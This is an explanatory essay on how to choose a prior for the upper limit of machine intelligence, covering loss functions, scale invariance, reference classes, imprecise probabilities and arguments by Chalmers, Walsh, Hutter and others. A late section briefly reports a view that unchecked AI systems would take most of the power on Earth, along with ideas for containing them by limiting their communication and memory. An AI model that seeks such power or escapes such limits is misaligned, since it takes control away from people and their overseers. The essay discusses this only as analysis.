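# Choosing a prior for the upper limit of machine intelligence when evidence is scarce

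## What a ceiling, a prior and a reference class are

Forecasts of artificial intelligence usually extend the past rate of improvement to estimate what systems will be able to do in five or twenty years. Every such forecast assumes something about where the trend stops, even if only that it stops after the forecast period ends. Nobody has seen machines reach the highest level open to them, so forecasters can't base this assumption on an observed limit. The question is what number to write down for the most machines could ever do, if all you know is that they can at least match some human abilities.

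A *ceiling* is the highest level of a stated ability that machines could reach under stated constraints. An estimate of a ceiling is meaningless unless it specifies both the ability and the constraints. "Intelligence" has no unit, so "a hundred times human level" means nothing until someone picks a quantity to count, such as problems solved per hour. The constraints matter because a machine limited to one building's electricity has a lower ceiling than a machine with a power station to itself.

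A *prior* is a probability distribution that a forecaster holds before taking particular evidence into account. Forecasters often get one from the average of a *reference class*, a set of cases they treat as comparable to the one at hand. For example, someone might ignore a builder's promises about a new kitchen and estimate how long it will take from how long the neighbours' kitchens took. This works reasonably well for kitchens, but a forecaster estimating the ceiling on machine ability has almost nothing to check her choice of class, unit and kind of average against, and those choices can change the answer by a factor of a thousand.

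### Limits of physics, software and budget

Physics sets the outermost ceiling. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. At room temperature that comes to about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a machine running on one watt can erase at most some $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits a second. A bound of this sort is a *physical limit*. It applies to computation, though, and turning it into a bound on an ability takes a further premise about how much computation the ability needs. (A computer that never erased anything would escape this particular bound, if anyone could build a useful one.)

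Better software can also stop improving performance on a fixed amount of hardware, and the point where this happens is called the *effective limit*. Mathematicians can prove where this limit lies for programs that sort a list by comparing items two at a time. Any such program needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons in the worst case for $n$ items, or about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most about 19 million, so no program of this kind can reduce the worst case by more than 3%. Nobody has a similar proof for drafting a contract or designing a drug. Researchers usually estimate the limit for such tasks in *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten) of *effective compute*, which is computation adjusted for software quality, so that an algorithm twice as efficient counts as twice the computation. In 2025, the research organisation Forethought published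 a range for the distance remaining to the effective limit.

Practical limits of cost and data will often be reached long before either of these. Nobody will build a system that costs more to train than anyone will pay, even if physics permits it, and a system that learns a skill from examples can't learn it without them. These limits change with prices and politics, so a practical ceiling needs a date. Two people whose ceilings differ a thousandfold may not disagree, because one could be thinking about the laws of thermodynamics and the other about next decade's budgets.

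### A floor, and the trouble with averages

What machines can already do is evidence about the ceiling. If they match people at some ability, the ceiling for that ability is at least 1 times human level, and any prior that gives weight to lower values is wrong. The forecaster can correct this by cutting the distribution off at 1 and scaling up what remains. Each further advance raises this lower bound. A success rules out every ceiling below the level reached, but a failure rules out very little, since the next system may succeed. Each lower bound applies to only one ability, so the fact that machines outdo people at arithmetic sets no lower bound on the ceiling for negotiation.

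A ceiling is a maximum, so the average performance in a class is not an estimate of it. Suppose that the performances in some class are spread evenly between zero and an unknown ceiling $C$. Their average is $C/2$. The best of $n$ performances is, on average, $\frac{n}{n+1}C$, so the best of nine falls short of the ceiling by an average of 10%. A forecaster who knows that the spread is even can estimate $C$ by doubling the average, but this correction depends on the shape of the spread, and nobody knows that shape for machine abilities.

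The reference class for an upper limit has to consist of ceilings, meaning the levels at which other processes stopped improving, or of ratios to a ceiling. One such ratio is the best human performance as a fraction of the best possible performance, on tasks where we know both. Averaging over minds, machines or AI systems so far would give a typical level of performance rather than a limit.

Averaging ratios can mislead, because the result depends on whether they are written as fractions or multiples. Suppose people reach half of the best possible performance on one task and a hundredth of it on another. The average fraction is 25.5%, from which a forecaster might conclude that the ceiling is about 3.9 times human level. If the forecaster instead writes the two ceilings as multiples of human level, 2 and 100, their average is 51.

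### What an error costs

Whether 3.9 or 51 is the better answer depends on what the "average" is for. A *summary* is a single number that stands for a whole distribution or class. The *mean* is the sum of the values, each weighted by its probability. The *median* has half the probability on either side. The *mode* is the most probable value, or the peak of the density for a continuous quantity. A *quantile* generalises the median, so the 75% quantile has three quarters of the probability below it. Each is the best guess under some *loss function*, a rule that sets the penalty for an error according to its size and direction.

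If the cost grows with the square of the error, the best guess is the mean. For a guess $x$ and an unknown quantity $Y$ with mean $\mu$, the expected cost is

$$E[(x-Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (x-\mu)^2,$$

and only the last term depends on the guess. If the cost grows in plain proportion to the error, the best guess is the median: nudging the guess upward by a little adds that much error whenever the truth lies below and saves as much whenever it lies above, so nudging pays until the two chances are equal.

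The same nudging argument works when underestimates and overestimates carry different penalties. If the penalty is $a$ for each unit of underestimation and $b$ for each unit of overestimation, the guess should rise until the probability below it reaches $a/(a+b)$. Someone for whom underestimating the ceiling is three times as bad as overestimating it should therefore report the 75% quantile. If guesses within some small margin carry no penalty and all other guesses carry the same penalty, the best guess is the centre of whichever narrow window holds the most probability. As the window shrinks, that guess becomes the mode. This is an odd way to penalise errors about a ceiling, since it treats a miss by a factor of two and a miss by a factor of a million as equally bad.

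Forecasting the mean minimises expected squared error, and forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error. This has long been known, but forecasters routinely ignore it, as Gneiting (2009) complains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. He simulates a volatile asset price and compares three forecasters. A statistician who knows the process behind the price predicts its true mean each day, an optimist always predicts 5, and a pessimist always predicts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist beats the statistician narrowly on absolute error and by a factor of nearly twenty on percentage error. The optimist wins on relative error, which divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome. The statistician wins only on squared error. Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a forecast must either disclose the loss function beforehand or name the summary they want, such as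 the mean or the median.

Most requests for a default estimate of the AI ceiling do neither.

### Changing the scale

Take a worked example. The ceiling on some ability lies between 1 and 10,000 times human level, and the forecaster knows nothing more. If she gives equal probability to every unit in the range, the mean and the median are both about 5,000. If instead she gives equal probability to every factor of ten, each of the stretches 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000 gets a quarter. This is a *log-uniform distribution*. Its median is 100, and its mean is

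$$\frac{10{,}000 - 1}{\ln 10{,}000} \approx 1{,}086.$$

The top stretch accounts for about 90% of that mean. Someone who reports 1,086 believes there is a 76% chance that the number is too high. Reporting it isn't a mistake if the harm from an error grows with the square of its size, but that 76% chance would surprise most people who read the figure.

If a colleague records the ceiling as a power of ten, 100 becomes 2 and 10,000 becomes 4. The median of the log-uniform prior on his scale is 2, which converts back to 100. The median converts correctly under any change of scale $g$ that keeps the order of the values, because if half of the probability lies below $m$, the same cases lie below $g(m)$. Other quantiles convert in the same way. The mean on the colleague's scale is also 2, which converts back to 100, but the mean on the original scale is 1,086. A mean converts correctly when the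 scale is only stretched or shifted, as from feet to metres, but in general it doesn't under a logarithm, a square or a reciprocal. This is why the two tasks above came out at 3.9 and at 51.

The mode is an even worse summary because it depends on the scale. The log-uniform prior's density is highest at 1 and falls steadily from there, so the "most likely" ceiling is exactly human level. On the power-of-ten scale, the same distribution is flat and has no single mode.

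This makes the median look like the natural default, and it is a reasonable one for someone who already has a distribution. But choosing the median means choosing absolute-error loss, or something equivalent to it, and measuring errors as proportions gives very different answers. Gneiting shows that under absolute percentage error the best guess is the median of a reweighted distribution, with each value's density divided by the value itself, and that under relative error the density is multiplied by the value instead. For the log-uniform prior, the best guess is about 2 under absolute percentage error and about 5,000 under relative error, even though the forecaster's beliefs are identical and either measure could be described as "the percentage by which you were off".

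The other, more basic problem is that a median doesn't help us choose a distribution. The figures 5,000 and 100 are both medians, and each would stay the same if we re-expressed its distribution.

### Equal probability, but per what?

The usual justification for spreading probability evenly is the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Pierre-Simon Laplace built his theory of probability on it around 1800, and John Maynard Keynes, who distrusted it, gave it its name. Few people object to using it to give each of three closed doors a 1/3 chance of hiding a prize when one of them does.

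Spreading probability evenly can give conflicting answers for continuous quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and someone must give the probability that a cube's side is half a foot or less. An even spread over side length gives 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a foot has a face area of 1/4 square foot, and face areas range from 0 to 1 square foot, so an even spread over face area gives 1/4. An even spread over volume gives 1/8. All three answers are about the same cubes, and the person answering knows equally little about length, area and volume.

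The same problem arises with machine ability. Suppose the ceiling is a speed between 1 and 10,000 times a person's. It can also be described as the time a machine takes, between 1/10,000 of the human time and all of it. A prior spread evenly over time puts about half its probability on speeds less than twice a person's, because those speeds correspond to times more than half as long as a person's.

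| What gets equal probability | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit of speed | 2,501 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Each factor of ten | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,086 |
| Each unit of time taken | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 9.2 |

Every entry is a speed in multiples of human speed, and each row is for a forecaster who knows only the range. The entries differ far more between rows than between the median and mean within a row, so the choice of row matters more than the choice between median and mean.

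The middle row has a respectable defence. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist and statistician, recommended it in the 1930s for positive quantities of unknown size, and the physicist Edwin Jaynes later derived it from a demand for consistency: in two problems where we have the same knowledge, we should assign the same probabilities. Suppose that one forecaster measures the ceiling in human levels, another uses a unit $c$ times smaller, and neither knows anything about the scale that the other doesn't. Then both should use the same density $f$. Since the second forecaster's numbers are all $c$ times larger, agreement between the two requires

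$$f(x) = c\,f(cx)$$

for every $c$. Setting $x = 1$ gives $f(c) = f(1)/c$. So the density must fall off as $1/x$, which is the log-uniform form. It also copes with powers and reciprocals, because $\ln x^k$ is just $k \ln x$, and a spread that is even over the one is even over the other. Speed and time then give the same answer, and so do length, area and volume. Lindy's rule, that a process of unknown duration has a median remaining life equal to its age, rests on a prior of this shape.

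The area under $1/x$ over all positive numbers is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution without a lower and an upper bound. The cube factory example gives no smallest cube, so we have to choose one. If the smallest side is 1/16 of a foot, the chance of a side below half a foot is 3/4, whether one works in length, area or volume. Reducing the smallest side to 1/1,024 of a foot raises that chance to 9/10. For the machine ceiling, the lower bound comes from evidence. If machines reach 100 times human level, the median in the worked example rises from 100 to 1,000. The upper bound is the bigger problem. With the lower bound at human level, raising the upper bound from 10,000 to a million moves the median from 100 to 1,000 and the mean from 1,086 to about 72,000. The choice of upper bound therefore needs its own justification, and a prior meant to express ignorance about the ceiling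 depends on a guess about the highest possible ceiling.

Astronomers face an extreme version of this problem. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, considers the chance that intelligent life arises on a suitable planet, which could be near 1 or extremely small. The observable universe has about $10^{21}$ rocky planets, so it probably contains other intelligent life only if that chance is above roughly $10^{-21}$. A log-uniform prior with a lower bound of $10^{-100}$ puts about a fifth of its weight above this threshold, but there is no particular reason to choose that bound. Lacki notes that fundamental physics would allow a lower bound of around $10^{-10^{122}}$, which would reduce the prior probability of other intelligent life to about 1 in $10^{122}$. No observation could then persuade someone with this prior that aliens exist, because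 fraud or hallucination would always be more likely.

He therefore suggests taking a second logarithm. If intelligence needs some number of independent conditions to hold, and we don't know even roughly how many, then perhaps the prior should be spread evenly over the logarithm of that number, which is a logarithm of a logarithm of the probability. His probability of other intelligent life in the observable universe is then 18%, and it ranges from 1.4% to 47% under other assumptions about the bound and about how often intelligence can appear on a planet. The result varies far less than before, but the double logarithm is another choice of scale and rests on its own argument. In the worked example, spreading weight evenly over $\ln(1 + \ln C)$ for ceilings $C$ from 1 to 10,000 gives a median of about 9.

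Jaynes also championed a more general recipe, the principle of *maximum entropy*. The entropy of a set of probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ is $-\sum p_i \log p_i$. It is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when they bunch together, and the recipe picks the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit what one knows. It can use knowledge that plain indifference has no room for. If one knows that a positive quantity has a certain mean, for instance, maximum entropy over its possible values gives an exponential distribution with that mean. (A forecaster who knew the mean of the ceiling would not need the recipe very badly.)

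When the only information is a finite list of possibilities, maximum entropy assigns them equal probabilities, so the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. Dividing the range from 1 to 10,000 into equal steps gives the first row of the table, and dividing it into four factors of ten gives the second. With infinitely many possibilities, there may be no flattest distribution, and the user must add a constraint from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no general theory of which constraint to apply when. Maximum entropy is a good method for avoiding further assumptions, but the user still has to supply the initial ones.

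### Which class?

An alternative to reasoning from symmetry is to count actual cases, but then one has to choose which cases to count. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and an insurer's tables will show a different death rate for each. In *The Theory of Probability*, Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, gave what is still the standard advice, which is to use the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics.

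Following this advice involves a trade-off, because narrowing the class makes its members more like the case at hand but leaves fewer of them, until only the case itself remains. The advice also doesn't settle which class to use when two overlap and neither contains the other, as with smokers and marathon runners when the insurer has data on too few people who are both. The narrowest natural class for the ceiling on machine intelligence is the final levels of other general-purpose learning machines, and it has no members. To get any statistics, the forecaster has to widen the class a long way, and each widening depends on a judgement about what makes two ceilings alike. The forecaster also has to decide what counts as one case. If seven of a class's ten tasks are variations on a single puzzle, its average mostly reflects that puzzle.

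*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem affects every account of probability with enough content to guide anyone, not just accounts like Reichenbach's that define probability by frequencies. Laplace's account shares probability out among the possibilities, so the result depends on how one divides them up, as it did with the cubes. On logical accounts, a probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, which varies with the evidence and the language used to describe it. On propensity accounts, a probability is the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce a kind of outcome, but any set-up belongs to many kinds, so the probability depends on which kind one chooses.

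Subjective accounts, which treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, can avoid choosing a reference class if they require only that the beliefs cohere with each other. Hájek objects that an account this permissive allows almost any number and gives no reason to be guided by it. If the account adds a stricter rule, for example that belief should match known frequencies, someone must again decide which frequencies to use.

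Hájek does think that half of the reference class problem disappears, because probability is fundamentally conditional. A person can have one probability of early death given that they smoke and another given that they run marathons, and the two don't contradict each other. Likewise, the median ceiling given that AI resembles the members of class A can differ from the median given that it resembles the members of class B, without either being wrong. Hájek concedes that the practical half of the problem remains, because a person who has to act still needs to know which number to use.

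*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when someone predicts many individual probabilities at once, but can't settle it for one individual. The ceiling is an individual case, because each ability has only one, and nobody can collect a thousand forecasts of it and check how they turned out.

### Holding many priors at once

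A forecaster who finds no reason to prefer one unit or one reference class could decline to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the view that ignorance calls for a set of probability distributions, and it compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one definite opinion. If one coin has landed heads on about half of a hundred tosses and another has never been tossed, someone who must name a single probability of heads says 1/2 for both. Someone who uses sets can show the difference in evidence by giving 1/2 for the first coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second.

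The philosopher Jake Chandler's argument for using sets of distributions closely fits the speed example. He argues that if you suspend judgement about a bounded quantity $X$, you should treat intervals of equal size alike, and you should also suspend judgement about $1/X$, which describes the same quantity in another way. The set of all distributions can meet both requirements, but no single distribution can, because one that is spread evenly over $X$ is spread unevenly over $1/X$.

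Such a set gives no single estimate. One that contains only the three priors in the table has medians from 2 to 5,000. Adam Elga, also a philosopher, illustrated the practical problem with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain 5. But each bet alone has an expected value anywhere between −10 and 15, so a person with the full set of priors seems free to reject first one and then the other, and so miss the sure gain. Elga at first claimed that no decision rule for sets could forbid this. Other philosophers produced one that does, which he acknowledged in an erratum, although that rule leads to strange choices in other cases.

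The more damaging objection is that evidence may never narrow a set of this kind. Let $H$ be the claim that the ceiling lies above 100 times human level, and suppose we find evidence that is nine times as probable if $H$ is true as if it is false. A committee member who began at 0.5 moves to 0.9. One who began at 0.0001 moves only to about 0.0009, and one who began at 0 stays there. If the committee started with every value from 0 to 1, it still has every value afterwards, and more such evidence doesn't change this. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is quite general.

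Even a set of priors that expresses no opinion can learn a lower bound on the ceiling. If a machine reaches 50 times human level, every ceiling below 50 becomes impossible. The standard rule for updating a set discards any prior that gave the observed event zero probability, and all the remaining priors, once updated, put the ceiling at 50 or higher. But the set can't learn anything about the region above that bound, which is the region the forecaster was asking about and where the evidence consists of hints such as slowing progress or shrinking returns.

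Peter Walley, a statistician who did much to develop the theory of sets of probabilities, accepts that starting from complete ignorance means ending in it, and he recommends starting from a set that expresses almost no opinion. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and denies that the total set is ever a legitimate state of belief. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs, and offers a solution to van Fraassen's factory problem. The arithmetic partly supports them. If the committee's opinions of $H$ run from 0.1 to 0.9, the same nine-to-one evidence moves them to between 0.5 and 0.99.

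But somebody chose 0.1 as the committee's lowest opinion, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the ceiling has no obvious grounds for choosing it over 0.01. If the lowest opinion had started at 0.01, the same evidence would have raised it only to 0.08. The appeal of sets was that belief would reflect only the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* takes up the resulting dilemma: evidence doesn't change the range of opinions in the full set, and the ways of fixing this seem to bring in opinions that no evidence supports.

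## The argument that humans are unlikely to be near the limit

Most people who expect machines to go far beyond humans argue at some point that humans are unlikely to be near the limit, because natural selection built the human brain under restrictions that engineers don't face. The brain has to run on about 20 watts, fit through a birth canal, and use cells that seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second. Selection also favoured people for leaving descendants, not for being good at physics. Nobody has found a reason why the limit on all possible minds should fall exactly where these restrictions left us, so it would be a strange coincidence if it did.

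### Chalmers and Walsh

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses this argument as one step in a longer case for superintelligence. He expects human-level AI to lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The move past human level relies on what he calls an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that is itself easy for people to improve. Machine learning is probably an extendible method, unlike human reproduction.

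An opponent could reply that humans are at a limit point in the space of possible intelligences. Perhaps no system can be more intelligent than we are. Or perhaps more intelligent systems are possible, but no easy path leads to them from minds like ours, or our ability to build minds happens to stop at human level. Chalmers finds little "antecedent plausibility" in these claims, though he thinks the possibility should be noted. In effect, he gives them a low prior, but he doesn't put a number on it.

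He returns to the subject when discussing structural obstacles, meaning ways that growth in intelligence could stall even without outside interference. He writes that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but that there is little reason to think human cognition is close to those limits. He adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached or approached an upper bound.

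It matters that human intelligence evolved recently, because evolution does sometimes reach a limit. Rod cells in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. But animals have depended on their eyes for some 500 million years, whereas our species has existed for around 300,000. If intelligence had stayed at one level through a hundred million years of pressure to improve, we would have some reason to suspect a limit, but human intelligence is too new to provide that kind of evidence.

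Chalmers also considers whether designers who improve minds in small steps might get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the design worse. He thinks this is less likely because minds can vary in so many ways at once, and because designers can also make larger changes to reach a promising design.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) grants that we have no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to a limit, but he argues that there is also little reason why the limit must be far beyond us. Besides physical limits such as the speed of light, he points to limits that emerge in complex systems, such as Dunbar's number, which caps the stable relationships in a human social group at 100 to 250. Walsh expected machines to outdo people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

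Dunbar's number is a weaker example than it seems. It comes from a correlation between brain size and group size among primates, which suggests that a larger brain could maintain more relationships, so it gives little reason to expect machines to be held to the human limit. But Walsh's main claim, that the ceiling need not be far above human level, doesn't depend on this example. It is also compatible with Chalmers's claim that the ceiling is not near human level, since both could be right if the ceiling were ten times human level.

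Chalmers and Walsh also discuss diminishing returns, where each generation of machines improves on the last by a smaller amount. Chalmers calls this perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and gives the example of a 10% gain followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started. In Walsh's example, each change is also half the size of the last, and the system never more than doubles its intelligence.

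These low limits depend on the assumption that each gain is half the one before. If each gain is instead 90% of the one before, the same initial gain of 10% leads to a limit of about 2.7 times the starting level. At 99%, the limit is about 17,000 times the starting level. So a forecaster who is sure that returns diminish still can't estimate the limit unless she also knows how fast they diminish.

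### How far above?

The coincidence argument works well against someone who gives special weight to the human level, for instance by reserving a 20% chance that nothing can be cleverer than a person. But we can't use it to decide where to put the probability we take away from that level.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the upper limit on some ability is between 1 and 10,000 times human speed. Three forecasters each spread their probability evenly, but over different things.

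| What gets equal probability | Chance that the ceiling is below 2 times human level | Chance that it is above 100 times human level |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of speed | 0.01% | 99% |
| Each factor of ten | 7.5% | 50% |
| Each unit of time taken | 50% | 1% |

All three forecasters give zero probability to a ceiling at exactly human level, because each spreads her probability over a continuous range. They disagree about whether a ceiling slightly above human level would be a coincidence. The forecaster who spreads her probability over speeds would consider it very unlikely, while the one who spreads it over times would bet on it at even odds.

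The chance that the ceiling is below twice human level also depends on the upper bound, as the median did. With an upper bound of 10 times human level, an even spread over factors of ten gives a 30% chance. With an upper bound of a million times human level, the chance is 5%.

Chalmers suggests that superintelligence might mean 100 times human intelligence. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the gains must continue for 49 generations to get there. To make this probable from ignorance alone, he needs a range of possible limits that extends well past 100 and a scale that doesn't put most of the probability near the bottom. Someone who uses Walsh's doubt to argue for a nearby limit needs a short range or a scale on which most of the possible limits are close to human intelligence. Neither article supplies these premises.

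Chalmers and Walsh both recognise that the choice of scale is a problem. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions well enough. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence is linear on a logarithmic scale, then assumes some "appropriate and reasonable" scale in the rest of his article. Intuition is a fair guide to whether a dog is brighter than a worm, but it is much less useful for judging whether a mind is ten or a thousand times as intelligent as Einstein. A forecaster needs that sort of judgement to place a distant ceiling.

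The data can also show a logarithmic relationship. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues (2022) that exponential improvements in hardware produce linear gains. If each tenfold increase in hardware raises performance by the same amount, a machine with 10,000 times the hardware is only four steps better.

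There may not even be a single human level to measure from, because a machine whose strengths and weaknesses don't match ours has no single position on a line from mouse to Einstein. A 2025 forum post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write code and speak dozens of languages, for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. Newer models may count better, but the objection to the graphs doesn't depend on this one failure.

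Chalmers avoids the need for a general measure of intelligence by restating his argument in terms of specific abilities. The restated argument covers any ability that machines can use to build successors with more of the same ability, such as programming, along with whatever other abilities rise with it. The forecaster then has to choose a separate range and scale for programming and for each other ability she cares about.

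### A scale that stops at one

One measure of intelligence has a built-in upper limit. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In its model, an agent, which could be a person or a program, sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Almost any test fits this description, including a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.

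Legg and Hutter then average the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of environments and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The definition caps this reward at 1. $K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1.

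Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low on this measure because it could only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards would score higher. The highest score goes to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far, weights the simpler ones more heavily, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but a machine might approximate AIXI.

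We know where the top of this measure's scale is, but not where humans are on it. Legg and Hutter say people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain specialises in handling human senses.

The weights also depend on the programming language, or strictly the reference machine, used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter regard the effect as small for reasonable machines, because switching machines changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. But a 10-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, so two reasonable machines could in principle give the same person quite different scores.

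Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether a bounded scale rules out an intelligence explosion. In a world that contained only noughts and crosses, it would. A perfect strategy exists, and a faster computer can't play better than perfectly. (Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no one can compute it.) Suppose, then, that perfect play in some game has intelligence $I = 1$, and that at each time $t$ before 1 the best program has intelligence $t$. Its intelligence rises smoothly towards 1 and stops. Now rewrite the scale as

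$$Y = \frac{1}{1-I}.$$

The same program has $Y = 1/(1-t)$, which goes to infinity as $t$ approaches 1. Every move it plays is the same as before.

Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because adding 0.001 to a program's score should make it only a tiny bit more intelligent. But he also sees a case against that scale, because in a society of nearly perfect agents a tiny lead might decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race.

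The rewritten scale is also useful for measuring reliability. If $I$ is the chance of getting a task right, then $Y$ is the average number of tasks up to and including the first failure. A small increase in $I$, from 99% to 99.9%, raises $Y$ from 100 to 1,000. That increase matters to anyone who wants a machine to work unsupervised for a month.

Imagine a forecaster who has no idea how high the best machine that anyone could build would score, and who spreads her probability evenly over $I$ from 0 to 1. Her mean and median are both 0.5. On the rewritten scale, the chance that $Y$ exceeds some value $y$ is the chance that $I$ exceeds $1 - 1/y$, which is $1/y$. The median of $Y$ is therefore 2, which is exactly what 0.5 becomes under the rewriting. The mean is

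$$\int_1^\infty y \cdot \frac{1}{y^2}\,dy = \int_1^\infty \frac{dy}{y} = \infty.$$

This is a *Pareto distribution*, whose tail falls off as a power of the quantity. Such a distribution can have an infinite mean and an ordinary median. The forecaster could make the mean finite by ruling out scores above 0.999, which gives a mean of 6.9. Ruling out only scores above 0.999999 gives a mean of 13.8. Each additional nine in the cutoff adds about 2.3 to the mean and hardly moves the median. The mean therefore depends on how close to perfection she thinks a machine could get, which she said she didn't know.

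Similar arithmetic applies to the place of humans. Suppose that the human score $h$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that machines could get arbitrarily close to 1. The ceiling is then $1/h$ times human level, which again has a median of 2 and an infinite mean. This is a problem for the coincidence argument. There is only a 1% chance that humans are in the top hundredth of the scale, as it implies, but there is a 50% chance that the ceiling is less than twice human level.

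Hutter doubts that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence but says he can't rule it out. Behaviour that people once called irrational often makes sense to them once they identify the goal behind it, so perhaps we already achieve our goals about as well as anything could. But he notes that dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans more intelligent than dogs, and he knows of no good argument that the series should stop with us.

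### Was language a one-off?

The comparison with animals is popular because it seems to show how far above humans the limit could be. Humans build spacecraft and chimpanzees don't, though their brains are broadly similar, so another modest change in brains might produce another leap of the same size. *How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay that its author labels as free speculation, disputes this. Only humans have complex language, which lets each generation build on what the last one learned, and that alone might explain most of our lead. The essay suggests that people could be, say, 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, with language accounting for the rest of the lead. If so, AI might produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", because a species can gain language only once.

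There is little evidence for the 1.5 figure. A girl known as Genie spent her first 13 years in isolation and never developed a first language. According to some researchers, she had a mental age of between 5 and 8 when she was 14. But she had also suffered severe abuse, so we can't tell from her case what a lack of language does by itself. The author accepts this and relies on a weaker claim, that language is a great advantage with or without extra intelligence. The author speculates that orangutans with language might over time outcompete people without it.

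If this is right, forecasters lose one of their main reasons to expect a distant ceiling, but that doesn't give them a reason to expect a near one, because language may not have been the last jump of its kind. One reply to the essay is that speech is a poor way to transfer knowledge. Training a student to the level of an unusually accomplished person takes years and often fails, whereas a computer could copy the accomplished mind, and might even merge two minds. Another part of the same reply is that our ancestors probably took over the world when they were only just clever enough to do it, since they would have done it sooner if they had been able to. On that view, our language is probably a primitive version of whatever gave us the advantage.

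The author agrees that copying and speed would give machines enormous advantages, and expects that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth. The remaining disagreement is about whether machines would *think* much better than we do, which matters for controlling them. People could prevent a group of artificial geniuses from communicating with each other, or limit their memory and processors.

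Much then depends on how efficient the brain's methods already are. Some problems are hard for any algorithm. For example, every known method for deciding whether a long logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. If learning and planning are like this and the brain is already close to the best possible method, then the effective limit for software is close to human level and only more hardware will help. If the brain's methods are far from the best, software alone could go much further. The author says we don't know which is true, and the replies don't settle it.

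### Speed, copies and training

Each constraint on brains suggests a way machines could be better, and some suggest by how much. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a figure for speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while by their account even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If it takes 1,000 sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could do the equivalent of a million spikes a second along one chain, and so could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

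They present this as a lower bound on what physics allows, based on hardware that existed in 2025, and consider 1,000 operations generous. They admit there is no consensus on how much circuitry it takes to work out whether a neuron should fire, but they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 sequential steps. If they are right, the range in the worked example, which ended at 10,000, was far too low for speed of thought.

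Inferring greater ability from this speed requires another premise. Walsh adapts a remark by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter argues that speeding up an agent while its surroundings stay the same gives it more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but that there may be a limit to what extra thought can get out of a fixed amount of information. A researcher who thinks 10,000 times faster will still have to wait three weeks for her bacteria to grow. She will solve problems that need only thought much sooner, provided she could have solved them eventually at normal speed.

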